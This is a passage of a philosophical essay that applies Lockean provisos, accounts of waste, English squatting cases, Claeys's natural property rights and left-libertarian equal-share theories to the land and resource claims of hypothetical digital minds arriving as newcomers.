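Spafford tests this with three people. X and Y have taken all the land, and Z arrives later. If only one of them would hire Z, she depends on that person's will and the proviso fails. If both would, she depends on neither, but X could have made Y's appropriation illegitimate by refusing to hire her, so Y's ability to acquire land legitimately depended on X's will. Adding a third landowner, or a thousand, only moves the problem back a step. Spafford concludes that early arrivals must leave as much unclaimed land for each latecomer as they took for themselves.

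The argument is clever, but it seems to hold Y to a stricter standard than Z. Z counts as free if she can get property by any means, including wages. In a large economy Y could do that too, whether or not X lets her have land. Spafford reads van der Vossen as committed to protecting the power to appropriate in particular, but a defender could drop that commitment. Even if equal shares follow, latecomers may not be better off with them. Kogelmann (2018) uses a formal model in *Enough and as Good* to argue that, on plausible assumptions, a weak proviso serves the aims behind equal shares better than a strong one.

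Spafford also considers whether the benefits of the whole system can justify each holding, as Schmidtz's game suggests. Perhaps justifying a whole also justifies its parts, as a life-saving operation justifies cutting open the patient's chest. But the operation would not justify leaving a small toy car inside the patient, because the car does nothing to save the patient's life. On this account, the system's benefits justify a holding only if the holding contributes to them.

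The idle copper looks a lot like the toy car. The best defence is that property works because owners are secure without having to prove that they are using their things well. On this view the contribution comes from the rule, and some copper will sit idle as a result. This defence is reasonable where use is hard to judge, as it was in the Massachusetts woods, but weaker for a warehouse that nobody has opened in thirty years.

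The remaining version, which most libertarians favour, requires appropriation to benefit others enough to make up for what they lose. Attas objected that this amounts to a duty to improve what one owns, which libertarians reject. Spafford replies that many of them could accept such a duty, since they admire markets for creating wealth. They might agree that people have no property right in land they let lie fallow, as long as owners need only use their land productively enough, not as productively as possible. This concession would help a newcomer challenge the family's title without relying on God or spoilage, while still protecting a farmer from a neighbour who could grow more.

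Spafford doesn't accept this version either, mainly because benefiting people does not give anyone authority to impose duties on them. Many people would be healthier if they had a duty to eat less sugar and obeyed it, but that doesn't entitle a stranger to impose the duty. Defenders of the proviso need to explain why property is different. One possible answer, based on Schmidtz's reefs, is that a fisherman who uses bleach ruins the reef for everybody else, while people who eat too much sugar mostly harm themselves. But this supports a duty not to use bleach, which is much less than making somebody the owner of the reef.

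### People who did not exist yet

No digital mind existed when somebody first took the meadow. Nozick's wording doesn't fit such latecomers well, since they were never free to use the land and so can't be "no longer" free to use it. It is also hard to say how they would have fared if nobody had taken it. If nobody had ever owned land, history would have gone differently and other people would have been born. When a decision affects who will exist, it is hard to show that it made those people worse off, because without it they would not have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that decisions about our contemporaries don't raise this difficulty.

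Taken strictly, the non-identity problem would leave latecomers with no complaint however little others had left them, and that can't be right. For example, a man whose parents met in the queue at the last water hole could not object to the price of the water, because he would not exist if there had been no queue.

A better method is to start the comparison when the newcomer arrives and ask what the newcomer could do if nobody owned the resource. Nozick's examples seem to work this way, because it makes no difference whether the shipwrecked sailor had been born when somebody took the island. In *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, a chapter of a 2023 book, Spafford uses a similar baseline, the nearest possible world in which the newcomer exists but the owner never did.

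The result then depends on what else disappears along with the owner. If only the family's title goes, and the factories and power lines stay, the newcomer could build its server hall on the meadow, so the family's refusal makes it worse off. If private property as a whole goes, there would be no hardware for a digital mind to run on, as with Paine's baseline. Almost anything would be better than that, so owners could treat the mind as badly as they liked, as long as it would rather run than not. A sensible baseline has to keep the economy that made the newcomer possible and still allow it to object to how people have divided up the resources.

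Spafford's own version doesn't do this, because it is so strict that practically nobody owns any natural resource. If someone claims a fishpond and thereby stops people from emptying it, most of them gain, but the claim fails because one person who only wanted fish this week loses. A digital mind could use this test to defeat the family's title, but its own title to the site would then fail if even one hiker wanted to walk there.

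Locke left open whether the proviso binds only the first taker. Nozick clearly thought it continued to apply. Attas agrees, arguing that there is no plausible reason to count a harm from the first taking but ignore an equal harm from a later sale. In *Locke and Limits on Land Ownership*, Shrader-Frechette (1993) also reads Locke's condition on taking land as permanent. This seems the better view, because if it matters whether a traveller can drink, it is hard to see why that should stop mattering once the water hole has a new owner.

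But a proviso that continues to apply is workable only if it does not demand too much. If owners had to leave every newcomer as much as the first taker had, each birth would reduce what everyone else could keep, and no title would last long. Nozick's baseline is low, so titles are secure until something like a drought occurs.

A population boom among digital minds would differ from a drought, because somebody would have caused it. Nozick thought causes mattered, and he remarked in a note that the case would be different if the owner's water hole had survived because he had taken special precautions. He didn't say whether an owner must make room for claimants whom somebody else has deliberately created. The minds would have done nothing wrong, so it would be harsh to reject their claim because of how they came to exist, though under Mill's rule they would have to turn first to whoever made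 them.

### One meadow and the whole stock

On most of these readings, how well off a person is depends on all the opportunities open to them, including what they can buy or earn. A single idle holding rarely makes much difference to that. The Earth has about 37 billion acres of land, so the family's meadow is less than one part in 300 million. If the family refuses to sell, the newcomer loses the difference between the meadow and the next best site, which might be a few miles of cable. If newcomers could reach unclaimed matter in space, they would have even more opportunities. The meadow would be like the water hole only if it had something the newcomer could not get elsewhere, such as the only usable grid connection in a region where the newcomer had to stay.

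The situation changes if every acre and every power station has an owner. Nozick would still see no breach while enough owners were willing to trade. But suppose no owner would deal with digital minds. Each refusal alone might do no harm, since the mind could turn to another owner, but together the refusals would leave it with no place to run. Nozick's rule covers this case, because it limits what an owner may do "in coordination with others or independently of them". The world would fail van der Vossen's standard sooner, once a mind had only one seller to turn to. If Spafford's argument about X, Y and Z is sound, any world that a few people have completely divided up fails that standard.

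Even so, the proviso gives the newcomer less than it might hope for. The owner of the last water hole may not charge whatever he likes, but he still owns it, and the sailor may stay on the island without becoming its owner. A digital mind in that position could claim electricity and somewhere to run at a fair price, but it would not acquire the meadow.

It is also unclear who would have to provide these things, since no single owner caused the shortage. One could start with whoever would lose least, so that the forgotten copper and the empty house came before a meadow that a family walks in, but nothing in Nozick's theory requires that order. A charge on all owners, paid to those who have been shut out, fits better because the owners caused the shortage together. Under Nozick's baseline, the charge would be small and might never be owed. It would be much larger if, as Cohen suggested, the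 earth had belonged to everyone jointly from the start.

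## What counts as waste: from Waldron and Simmons to the squatters' cases

A newcomer who can't show that it is worse off because of the family's title may still complain that the family is wasting the meadow. This complaint needs no baseline, because it concerns what owners do with their property, not what they have left for others. But it needs an account of waste, which Locke never gave. He wrote of rotting fruit and uncut grass, and his readers have had to decide whether owners waste a thing only by letting it perish, or also by leaving it unused. If owners also waste a thing by using it less productively than somebody else would, a productive enough newcomer has a claim against nearly every owner.

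### Perishing, disuse and due use

Jeremy Waldron, in *The Right to Private Property* (1988), read the spoilage proviso narrowly. Owners break it, he wrote, only if their goods "actually perish", so nobody can say that a farmer's apples have stopped being his until they have rotted. Andrew Jason Cohen (2010), in *A Conceptual and (Preliminary) Normative Exploration of Waste*, doubts that Locke meant this. If wasted property goes back to the common, there has to be something left to go back, and rotten apples are no use to anyone. (This Cohen is a philosopher at Georgia State University, not the G. A. Cohen who wrote about the two farmers.)

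The objection works for apples but less well for land. When the grass rots, the field is still there the next spring, and Locke thought another person might take it. On Waldron's reading, a newcomer could therefore claim neglected land, but a claim to rotten apples would always come too late.

Waldron also let owners judge what counts as a use, "however wasteful it may be to someone else". On his view, people who have improved land lose the right to decide what happens to it only if they stop deciding, or if they permanently ruin it for everybody. The family has decided to keep its meadow as it is, so its title is safe. But Waldron condemned the growers in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, who leave oranges to rot under guard to keep the price up, because he thought such owners hold things "purely to beggar" their neighbours. The verdict seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with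 letting owners judge, since a higher price is useful to the growers.

A. John Simmons, in *The Lockean Theory of Rights* (1992), held that owners must keep using a thing or it returns to the common, even if it has not spoiled. He thought the idle rich could waste land by leaving it unused, and that people who melted down their money and scattered it over the ground would be wasting that too. But he did not measure use by output. He argued that people need property to carry out their own plans, and that anyone who takes what a neighbour has already made part of a legitimate plan denies the neighbour an equal freedom. On this view, a newcomer may take whatever is no longer part of its owner's plans, but having a better plan does not entitle the newcomer to more.

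Gopal Sreenivasan went further in *The Limits of Lockean Rights in Property* (1995). He found in Locke a "due-use condition" on goods other than money, in addition to the duty not to let things spoil. A newcomer will want to know how much use is due. If owners must get as much use from a thing as it allows, hardly any meet the condition, and most farmers fail it. But "due" could also mean a fitting kind of use. A. J. Cohen makes a related point about running water, which people ought to use, but not by leaving a tap on because they like the sound. Few people would object in the same way to using a meadow for walks.

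Here is roughly how the three readings apply to the three holdings:

| Reading | Meadow | Copper | Decaying house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldron | The family keeps it | The trader keeps it, since it has not perished | The owner loses it as it falls apart, unless the decay is useful to her |
| Simmons | The family keeps it, because the walks are part of its plans | The trader keeps it if he is waiting for a better price, but not if he has forgotten it | The owner loses it unless she still has plans for it |
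| Sreenivasan | The family keeps it if ten days of walks a year are due use | The trader loses it unless it counts as money | The owner loses it |

The readings differ most clearly on the copper. The trader could tell Sreenivasan that the metal is his savings, though that argument would be stronger for gold.

### Waste, hoarding and lost opportunities

A. J. Cohen tried to define waste before asking what is wrong with it. He settled on a process that makes something useful less useful and yields less benefit than it loses, with both measured on the same scale, and he also counted the result of such a process as waste. He rejected defining waste as the underuse of something people should use, partly because people can also waste a thing by using too much of it. On his definition, petrol burned on a journey is not wasted if the journey is worth more than the petrol. The house is a clear case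 of waste, unless repairing the roof would cost the owner more than the decay does.

On this definition, leaving a thing alone does not waste it if it stays as useful as it was. A. J. Cohen thinks people who leave a forest standing are not wasting the trees, though they may be wasting an opportunity. He is inclined to say the same about wind and sunshine that nobody turns into power. The sunlight falling on a hundred acres could run a great deal of computation, and a newcomer might well call it a waste to use it only to grow grass. In A. J. Cohen's terms, the family is wasting at most an opportunity it doesn't want.

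He applies the same distinction to Locke's view of America. The Native Americans were declining to make their land more valuable, not making it less valuable, which might count as hoarding. A. J. Cohen suspects that Locke leaned towards seeing waste as economic inefficiency, and so mistook other ways of valuing land for failures to use it. The copper is also a case of hoarding, so a complaint about it, unlike one about a house that is falling down, depends on how badly other people needed it.

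Even real waste does not cost the owner his title in A. J. Cohen's paper, since he leaves that question for another essay. His two conclusions are about refusing to help:

- Suppose one person needs something to survive, and another has it, is avoidably wasting it and won't let the first make greater use of it. The owner may be acting wrongly.
- If the owner is wasting it by his own standards, and the other person needs it to survive by hers, the owner is definitely acting wrongly.

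A digital mind about to lose its power could use the second conclusion against an owner who admitted he was letting a working generator rust, but not against the family, who are wasting nothing by their own standards.

Those standards can differ a great deal. One of A. J. Cohen's examples is Shiprock, a rock formation on Navajo land. He supposes that it is sacred to the Navajo and that a drug company sees life-saving potential in it. Someone who holds the rock sacred does not waste it by leaving it alone, whatever the company could make of it. But he thinks owners can be wrong about waste, because the standard is what is really good for a person. Someone who pays an absurd price for an umbrella normally wastes money even if she is pleased with it. By this standard, an owner who enjoys watching his apples rot may still be wasting them, but somebody else may have to judge what is good for him.

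Gordon Hull (2009) proposed a definition that is more useful to newcomers. In an article on intellectual property, he held that there is waste only if three conditions are met:

- some demand goes irrevocably unmet;
- the goods that could satisfy it already exist;
- property claims prevent this.

Whether a thing is wasted therefore depends on who else wants it. The copper was not wasted when everyone who wanted copper could buy it, but it probably was wasted during a shortage, if going without for years counts as irrevocable.

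Hull's conditions are far too generous to newcomers who want land, because they leave out what the owner is doing with it. A house with a family living in it would count as wasted whenever a homeless person had nowhere else to go. This causes little trouble with songs and inventions, because other people can use them without stopping the owner from doing so. For things that only one party can use at a time, Hull would need to add a condition that the owner is not using the thing, which reopens the dispute about what counts as use. Under his first condition, anyone able to create new demand, for instance by copying a digital mind, could also turn a neighbour's property into waste.

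A. J. Cohen also objects that Hull's conditions leave out some real waste. He thinks a great musician's work is wasted if nobody has heard of it, even though there is no unmet demand and no owner is preventing its use.

Helga Varden comes closest to treating inefficiency as waste. In a 2006 article on Locke she gave the example of growing tomatoes in the north of Finland. She argued that it is doubtful whether such an inefficient activity is rational at all, and that the line between inefficiency and waste then disappears. But her farmer fails by his own aim, since he could get far more tomatoes in almost any other way, and she was not comparing him with a neighbour who had better plans for the field.

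But what is rational depends on the alternatives, and newcomers could change those. If digital minds could supply tomatoes for almost nothing, growing them for a living in Kent would make no more sense than growing them in Lapland. A person who grew them for pleasure would still have a good reason to, and the family would still have a good reason to keep its land for walks, because no machine can take those walks for it. Productive newcomers would therefore threaten working farms before land kept for enjoyment, the opposite of what Locke's praise of the industrious would lead us to expect.

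An owner is not wasting something merely because a newcomer would use it better. That would follow only if Sreenivasan's "due use" meant the greatest possible use, or if Hull's conditions applied to land unchanged, and in either case most people would be wasting their own homes.

### Two buildings in Nottingham and a garden near Heathrow

In 2012 Parliament made it a crime to squat in a residential building in England and Wales. Ministers spoke up for hard-working property owners. In *Spoilage and squatting*, Harding (2019) asks whether Locke, who based ownership on work, would have sided with an owner whose building was falling down. The paper is a philosophical argument with two examples from Nottingham. Harding takes most of the details from Indymedia, a website where activists posted their own news, so the evidence mostly reflects the squatters' side.

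The first occupation began in 2005 in a row of boarded-up council houses. The building the squatters entered first had been empty for seven years. They called the place ASBO, short for "A Simple Building Occupation" and a joke about the court orders that Britain then used against antisocial behaviour. They cleared used needles out of the garden, mended holes and took the boards off the windows. Then they opened a bicycle workshop, a shop where everything was free and a kitchen that served cheap meals made from food that shops had thrown away. Later they housed refugees. The council tried to evict them at first but then let them stay, partly because of the improvements and the neighbours' response. After several years the squatters fell out and the project ended, and a year later the place was back in its old condition.

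The second building was JB Spray, a disused factory nearby. City planners had listed the factory and its chimney as at risk, and noted that the owner would not sell it or find a use for it, although he could have had a grant. Squatters removed dead pigeons, unblocked toilets and put on films and art shows. The owner's agents evicted them more than once, and according to the squatters the building got worse whenever it stood empty.

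JB Spray is the better test of the argument. The council owned the ASBO houses and eventually agreed to the occupation, so nobody had to decide whether the squatters could stay against the owner's will. The owner of the JB Spray factory refused, so Harding has to explain why that refusal should not settle the matter.

In Harding's view, money lets a person own any number of buildings, as long as she keeps them in some use or repair, or sells the ones she can't look after. When an owner lets a building become derelict and won't sell it, she loses her exclusive right to it. A housing shortage strengthens the case against her, because Locke wanted property to preserve people, and a shortage means that "enough, and as good" is not left for those without homes.

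The political philosopher Alan Ryan provided a way to tell a derelict building from one that is merely empty. He wrote in 1984 that ownership requires "continuing rather than continuous use". People should not lose their beds whenever they get up. A family on holiday is still using its house, and so is an owner who maintains an empty building while planning what to do with it. In Harding's example, a coffee cup left on a desk during a break still belongs to its owner, but if cups are short, others may take one that has been abandoned by the office sink until it grows mould.

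Harding would let the squatters use the building while it would otherwise be decaying, provided they improve it, but would not give them title. The owner can have it back when she has a use for it, but may not evict them just to let it go on rotting. Tucker would have given them the house outright, which is closer to Locke's own words, since Locke wrote that what people waste "belongs to others". Harding doesn't go that far because Locke also objected strongly to taking people's property without their consent. The compromise is sensible, but it doesn't quite match what Locke wrote in either passage.

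Harding also imagines two groups of squatters who do equally good repairs. One includes people with nowhere else to live and opens the building to the neighbourhood. The other could easily afford to rent and keeps the building to itself. Only the first has a strong claim. Useful work would have been enough to appropriate something that nobody owned, but Harding thinks that taking over somebody else's property needs a better reason. This counts against a newcomer whose whole case is productivity. A digital mind with plenty of money and electricity that wanted a derelict factory to run more hardware would be in the position of the well-off squatters.

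The argument is weakest in its reply to owners who say dereliction serves a purpose. An owner might be saving the cost of demolition, or keeping a portfolio of buildings as security for loans. Harding calls such benefits dubious, but borrowing against a building is an ordinary way to use it in an economy with money. Waldron's reading would protect this owner and Sreenivasan's might not, so the squatters' case depends on which of them is right about use.

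Harding makes a similar case for Grow Heathrow, a group that in 2010 occupied an abandoned market garden in Sipson, a village where Heathrow wanted to build a third runway. Local residents described years of pollution, noise and car-breaking in breach of planning rules there. The occupiers cleared the site, grew food on it and offered to buy it, but the owner, Lewdown Holdings, refused. In June 2017 a judge authorised their eviction, holding that a private landowner may put land to "any form of lawful use, including doing nothing with it". The judge thus treated ownership as including a liberty that Bone thinks legislators could leave out.

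The garden case adds another test, harm to neighbours. Harding admits that nobody can say exactly when continuing use stops, but suggests that the line lies about where neglect starts to affect people nearby. This makes the argument much safer for owners, because drug dealing and falling masonry are easier to recognise than disuse. It also protects a woman who plants flowers where her neighbour would have planted vegetables. Neither the meadow nor the copper in its warehouse harms anyone, so neither would be open to newcomers.

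A derelict factory with a good electricity supply would suit a digital mind well, and lending it to one might be easier than lending it to people. When the owner returned, the digital mind could move its hardware out and run copies of its software elsewhere in the meantime, if other hardware were available. Copper is harder to lend, because the digital mind could melt it down and return it only by dismantling whatever it had built with it.

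### Claeys on productive use

Grow Heathrow lost because courts don't usually ask whether an owner is using the land. Someone who walks across a field without permission trespasses even if the field is empty and comes to no harm. Yet under the rule of adverse possession, a squatter becomes the owner after enough years. In *Locke Unlocked*, the American legal scholar Eric Claeys (2012) builds on Simmons and several other Locke scholars to argue that one Lockean theory can explain both rules.

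The theory starts from labour, in the sense of purposeful action that meets needs or makes life better. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Natural Property Rights* (2025), a blog post introducing his book of that name, Claeys sets out four elements. Owners must use a thing productively, for their own good or someone else's. They must also make their claim clear to their neighbours. Two provisos can then limit the right:

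- Under the necessity proviso, people may use someone else's property if their lives, safety or property depend on it.
- Under the sufficiency proviso, they may use property that others have already taken if there are not enough unowned resources left for them.

Claeys treats the ban on waste as the other side of the duty to use things productively, so it does not appear separately on the list.

"Productive" covers more here than it would in a factory. Citing Locke's man who liked the colour of a piece of metal, Claeys counts the enjoyment of beauty as productive use. His main example is close to the family's case. Marshall fences off some land as a forest park, where he and other conservationists can enjoy the trees. Taney and Chase, who are poor and have no land, want to farm it and graze animals there. Marshall has the better claim, because he was there first and his use is productive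 "in some sense". But the claim can fail in three ways:

- If neither he nor his friends ever visit the park, Taney and Chase may take all of it.
- If he has turned all the available land into parks, they may break his fences and take enough to live by.
- If they are starving, they may take what they need to survive, but not the park itself.

This theory lets the family keep its meadow by walking in it, but sets no threshold for how rarely they could go before they counted as never visiting.

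Claeys considers the comparison of outputs in a variation on *Kelo v. City of New London*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2005. Suppose a homeowner's use of her plot is worth $200,000 and a developer says he could make it worth $500,000. A utilitarian official might transfer the plot to the developer and compensate the owner. Claeys replies that officials know she values her home at more than $200,000, because she hasn't sold it, but they can't know how much more, or be sure of the developer's figure. In the real case the Court let the city go ahead, but the city cancelled the project after the developer fell behind schedule. Claeys therefore thinks that if an owner uses her land in any minimally productive way, officials should treat the two uses as impossible to compare and protect her title.

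This argument is partly about ignorance, so it would weaken if people knew more. A newcomer could prove that it was in earnest by offering a huge sum, and if it could get ten thousand times as much out of the land, officials might reasonably guess that the family's attachment was not worth that much. But then they would have a case for buying the land, not for saying that the family had wasted it. Claeys allows compulsory purchase for projects such as irrigation canals, as long as it is strictly necessary and the owner receives compensation and shares in the benefits. A server hall would have trouble meeting these conditions unless it could be built nowhere else. (His other reason, that moving property to better users would make every owner insecure, is an argument in its own right.)

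### Why trespassers lose and some squatters win

Courts protect owners who are doing nothing with their land, which seems odd if ownership depends on use. Claeys argues that the law encourages use indirectly. Control over who enters lets owners make long-term plans and put a lot of work into them. A shepherd needs only a right to graze undisturbed, but nobody would build a ship foundry on land that strangers could enter whenever the machines were idle. Courts therefore presume that an owner in control will use the land well, and mostly don't check whether they do.

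The presumption can look harsh. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), snow blocked the road a company needed to deliver a mobile home, so it asked a couple named Jacque if it could tow the home across their empty, snow-covered field. They refused, but the company did it anyway, without damaging the field. A jury gave the Jacques one dollar for the trespass and $100,000 in punitive damages, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld. Larissa Katz thinks the court was wrong, because crossing the snow did not interfere with the owners' agenda of farming. Claeys calls it a close case but sides with the court, since the company could have waited and had knowingly ignored the refusal.

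One of the exceptions helps newcomers. The common law used to presume that landowners owned the air above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, lawmakers and judges took the upper air, which hardly anyone had ever used, away from the owners so that pilots could fly through it. This is probably the best precedent in Claeys's paper for giving newcomers something that owners barely use, but it has two limits. Owners can still object to flights that are low and loud enough to disturb what they do on the ground, and Claeys justifies the change partly by the cheap travel that landowners themselves gain from it. A cable far below the meadow would fall within both limits if it also benefited the family, but a building on the meadow would not.

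Necessity is another exception. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a man caught in a storm tied his boat to a private dock, and the dock owner's servant pushed it off. The Vermont Supreme Court held that the boat's owner could sue. A person in such an emergency has to pay for any damage and leave when the storm is over.

Adverse possession goes furthest, because it transfers the title. A squatter has to occupy the land openly, continuously and to the exclusion of others, without permission, for a period fixed by law. Claeys thinks the owner loses mainly because of neglect. The squatter's work matters less, though it shows that she is likely to use the land in future and makes her the obvious person to have it once the owner's moral right has gone. If work alone were enough, anyone could gain title by building on a neighbour's field.

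This rule is very narrow, so it supports the newcomer less than it seems to. Claeys admits that owners can neglect land in many other ways, such as staying away for years and not paying the taxes on it, but he would not extend the rule to land that somebody calls "underused". Speculators would then press governments to end other people's titles, and officials would have to choose between the speculators. An owner who has done nothing with her land for decades can still defeat a squatter by going to court in time. So an idle owner's right fades in his moral theory, but under the law he defends she usually keeps the land if she is paying attention.

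Some Canadian courts look more closely at the owner's plans. A squatter there succeeds only if her use of the land is inconsistent with them. An owner who plans to build in ten years does not lose the land to someone who grows vegetables on it for nine. The family would have less protection, because it intends to leave the meadow as it is, and almost any use by a newcomer would conflict with that. To keep its land, it would have to notice the newcomer and go to court. A hall full of servers would not be difficult to notice, but something small in a corner the family rarely visits might be.

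Claeys's 2025 book *Natural Property Rights* discusses adverse possession together with claim communication, which suggests he now gives more weight to whether neighbours can tell that someone still claims the land. That would help the copper trader, whose locked warehouse makes his claim clear even though he does nothing with the metal.

The sufficiency proviso is the part of the theory that offers newcomers the most, and Claeys has stated it in more than one way. In the 2025 version, people may use owned resources when there are not enough unowned ones. Almost all useful land now has an owner, so read literally, this version already gives every landless person a claim. The proviso is much milder in *Locke Unlocked*, where Marshall could answer Taney and Chase by showing that there was land they could buy. Claeys would also rather not meet such claims by redistributing land. *Limiting Ownership*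 (2025), a chapter of the book, lists progressive taxation and welfare among the limits that natural rights allow. Claeys bases the theory on people's natural capacities to survive, reason and flourish, but if a digital mind came within it at all, it could expect help from a tax on owners before it could expect land.

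## Equal shares of the earth and a growing number of claimants

Claeys sees a tax that helps people without enough as a limit on rights that owners otherwise have. Left-libertarians see it as payment for something the owners never fully owned. Like George, they think land belongs equally to everyone because nobody made it, so whoever holds more than an equal share owes the others for the excess.

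Hillel Steiner developed one version of this view in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), and Michael Otsuka developed another in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003). *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, by Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, sets out what the versions share. Full self-ownership means that nobody may use a person's body or labour without that person's permission. The natural resources that belong to everyone are land, water, air and minerals in their unimproved state.

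The three philosophers defend equal shares without trying to derive them from self-ownership. They argue that a talented person can plausibly claim more of what she helps to produce, but that talent is a poor reason for giving her more of the unowned earth. The same goes for a productive newcomer.

Under joint ownership, G. A. Cohen's farmer B could have refused to let A fence off a field. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, reject joint ownership because owning yourself means little if you need everybody's consent to use anything, and because people who don't exist yet can't consent.

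### A price and a limit

Steiner holds that anyone may take unowned land without asking, but must pay everyone else their share of its full competitive value. Vallentyne (2013), in *Peter Vallentyne's Reply to Eric Mack*, explains that this is the value an auction or a free market would set on the rights to the unimproved resource.

Suppose the world's natural resources are worth 1,000,000 units and there are 1,000 people. Everyone pays the value of what they hold into a fund and draws 1,000 units from it. A woman whose land is worth 5,000 pays 5,000 and draws 1,000, so she owes a net 4,000. Someone with no land receives 1,000. The woman may leave her land idle as long as she pays.

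This is close to George's tax with an equal dividend, except that Steiner wanted a global fund. In the review essay *Left-Libertarianism*, Fried (2004) suggests that the mildest scheme, a land tax that compensates present owners and stays within one country, would probably change little in the United States.

According to a review of his *Libertarianism without Inequality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Otsuka instead lets people acquire unowned resources only if this leaves nobody else at a disadvantage in "opportunity for welfare". He measures welfare by the self-interested preferences a person would have after ideal deliberation. Someone who needs expensive care to live as well as her neighbours may therefore take more than they do. Someone who takes too much has no good title to the excess, but giving it up is not the only remedy. Steiner and Vallentyne, who defend a similar rule,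 let people who hold too much pay compensation instead.

Otsuka does give people one claim to actual land. Anyone who doesn't want to belong to a political society may leave with a plot and form a society of one, which he calls a "monity". This claim doesn't let them choose the family's meadow over another plot of suitable value.

In *Libertarianism without inequality*, a blog post about the book, Bertram (2003) thought Otsuka's limit far too strict, because before taking a field a person would have to check how it affected everyone's opportunities relative to their own. He suggested a fixed standard instead: people may take what they like as long as others can still live independently and do a range of valuable things. Otsuka replied in the comments that this would let one person claim 90% of the earth if the remaining 10% was just enough for everyone else. Bertram admitted that he had no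 ready response, but guessed that such an unequal split would in practice reduce what the others could do.

### Dividing a million units

With total value T and N claimants, an equal share is T/N. If T is 1,000,000, the share is 1,000 units with 1,000 claimants, 100 with 10,000 and 10 with 100,000. The woman with land worth 5,000 owes 4,000 in the first case and 4,990 in the third, although her land hasn't changed and she has done nothing new.

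In practice, T would not stay fixed. Vallentyne accepts that raw resources get their value from what people could do with them, so newcomers who can do a lot with land will push its price up. Suppose the number of claimants rises a hundredfold and the value of all land rises tenfold. The equal share then falls from 1,000 to 100 instead of to 10, but the woman's land is now worth 50,000, so she owes 49,900. That is much more than she would owe if T stayed fixed, and someone with land but little money would struggle to pay it.

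Bertram's fixed standard protects early holders better than equal division does. Suppose 3 units are enough for a decent life. When 99,000 newcomers join the first 1,000 people, they can claim 297,000 units, which leaves the first thousand an average of 703 each instead of 10. There is enough to give everyone 3 units until there are about 333,000 claimants. Steiner and Vallentyne agree that everyone must have at least a decent share, but they think it unfair to guarantee only that when there is enough for everyone to live wonderfully.

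Otsuka's rule needs a different formula. Let cᵢ be the amount of resources that claimant i needs to gain one unit of welfare. If everyone is to reach the same level w, claimant i must receive cᵢ × w, and all these amounts must add up to T. So

w = T / (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N).

Take 10,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 need 100 units of resources for each unit of welfare and 9,000 need only 1. The costs add up to 109,000, so w is about 9.17. Each costly claimant gets about 917 units of resources and each cheap one about 9. Here is how that compares with two other ways of dividing the same million:

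| Rule | Each costly claimant gets | Each cheap claimant gets | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100 | 100 | 901,000 |
| Equal welfare | 917 | 9 | about 91,700 |
| Greatest total welfare | 0 | 111 | 1,000,000 |

Otsuka's rule of equal welfare moves resources in the opposite direction from a utilitarian transfer. A utilitarian takes everything from the claimants who need more resources for each unit of welfare, because the same resources do a hundred times as much good elsewhere. Otsuka's rule gives fewer resources to claimants who need fewer to reach the same welfare. One of Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries that needed only a hundredth of a unit of resources for each unit of welfare would get about 0.09 units. It would have little ground for complaint, since it would be as well off as everyone else.

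The formula simplifies Otsuka's view in two ways. It assumes that every extra unit of resources adds the same amount of welfare, which is rarely true of people. It also equalises welfare itself, whereas Otsuka wants to equalise the opportunity for welfare, so someone who squanders a fair share has no claim to more. His approach also considers what people can achieve with their own abilities. A claimant who needs few resources per unit of welfare, and who could already reach ten units by working, would be above the common level of 9.17 and would get nothing from the million.

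Equal welfare also makes the early holders' shares shrink more slowly than equal shares would, provided the newcomers need fewer resources to reach the same welfare. Suppose 1,000 early holders have 1,000 units each. Under equal shares, 1,000 newcomers would cut the early holders' shares in half. Under equal welfare, it would take 100,000 newcomers who each need one-hundredth as much as an early holder, but only 1,000 who need the same amount. A designer could therefore increase a new kind of mind's claim by making it need more resources to reach the same welfare.

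Steiner's rule is much easier to apply, because assessors can look up prices but not cᵢ. A newcomer could exaggerate its needs, and comparing welfare is hard even between humans and harder still with minds of a different kind.

### Who counts, and who pays for them

N depends on which beings have rights. Steiner and Vallentyne write that libertarians have always tied rights to the ability to make choices, and so have usually denied them to young children and most animals. On that view, a digital mind that could choose and plan might have a claim to a share even if it felt nothing, while one that could suffer but not choose would have none. Vallentyne has proposed a compromise, partly to cover children and animals, in which a being's choices come first but its interests also give it rights. If all children and animals had equal shares, N would be enormous even without digital minds.

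The philosophers usually begin with a fixed number of people. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Otsuka's book considers how to divide a desert island among childless shipwrecked adults. Steiner and Vallentyne allow the number to change. In one of their examples, 10 people share resources worth 90 units, so each may hold 9 without owing anyone anything. Then 20 more people come into existence through natural forces. The fair share falls to 3, and anyone with more must give up the excess or pay for it. The early holders did no wrong by taking 9, but their ownership always depended on nobody being left with less than a fair share.

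The answer changes if somebody deliberately creates the newcomer. Suppose two people share 60 units equally and one, A, creates a third person. A can't cut everyone's share to 20, because the other original holder had a right to 30 and did nothing to reduce it. The new person also has a right to 30, so A must hand over his entire share. Steiner and Vallentyne compare this to A using up 20 of his units, after which he could not demand an equal share of what was left.

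The rule is attractive because it makes people bear the consequences of their own decisions. If each parent has one child, every share passes down a generation. But the rule leaves A with nothing unless he has other wealth or can earn a living.

The protection also fails when the creator can't provide the newcomers' shares. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that the newcomers keep their rights in that case, and that everyone else must then provide. In the example of a million units and 1,000 people, someone who creates 99 newcomers owes them 99,000 units but has only 1,000. If the other 999 people divide all the units, including his, equally with the 99, each gets about 911 instead of 1,000. The 999 each lose about 9% of their share, and they would lose more than 90% if he had created a hundred times as many newcomers, as somebody copying software easily could. Requiring the creator to set aside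 what he will owe beforehand, in the spirit of Mill's rule about having children, would protect the others better than demanding it afterwards.

On Otsuka's reading of "enough, and as good", as Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka describe it, members of each generation must make sure that resources at least as valuable as those they acquired become unowned again when they die, so the next generation has opportunities as good as theirs. This works when the population is steady. If the next generation is a hundred times larger, leaving the same total gives each member a hundredth as much. Giving each member as much as the previous generation had would mean leaving a hundred times the value or having far fewer descendants.

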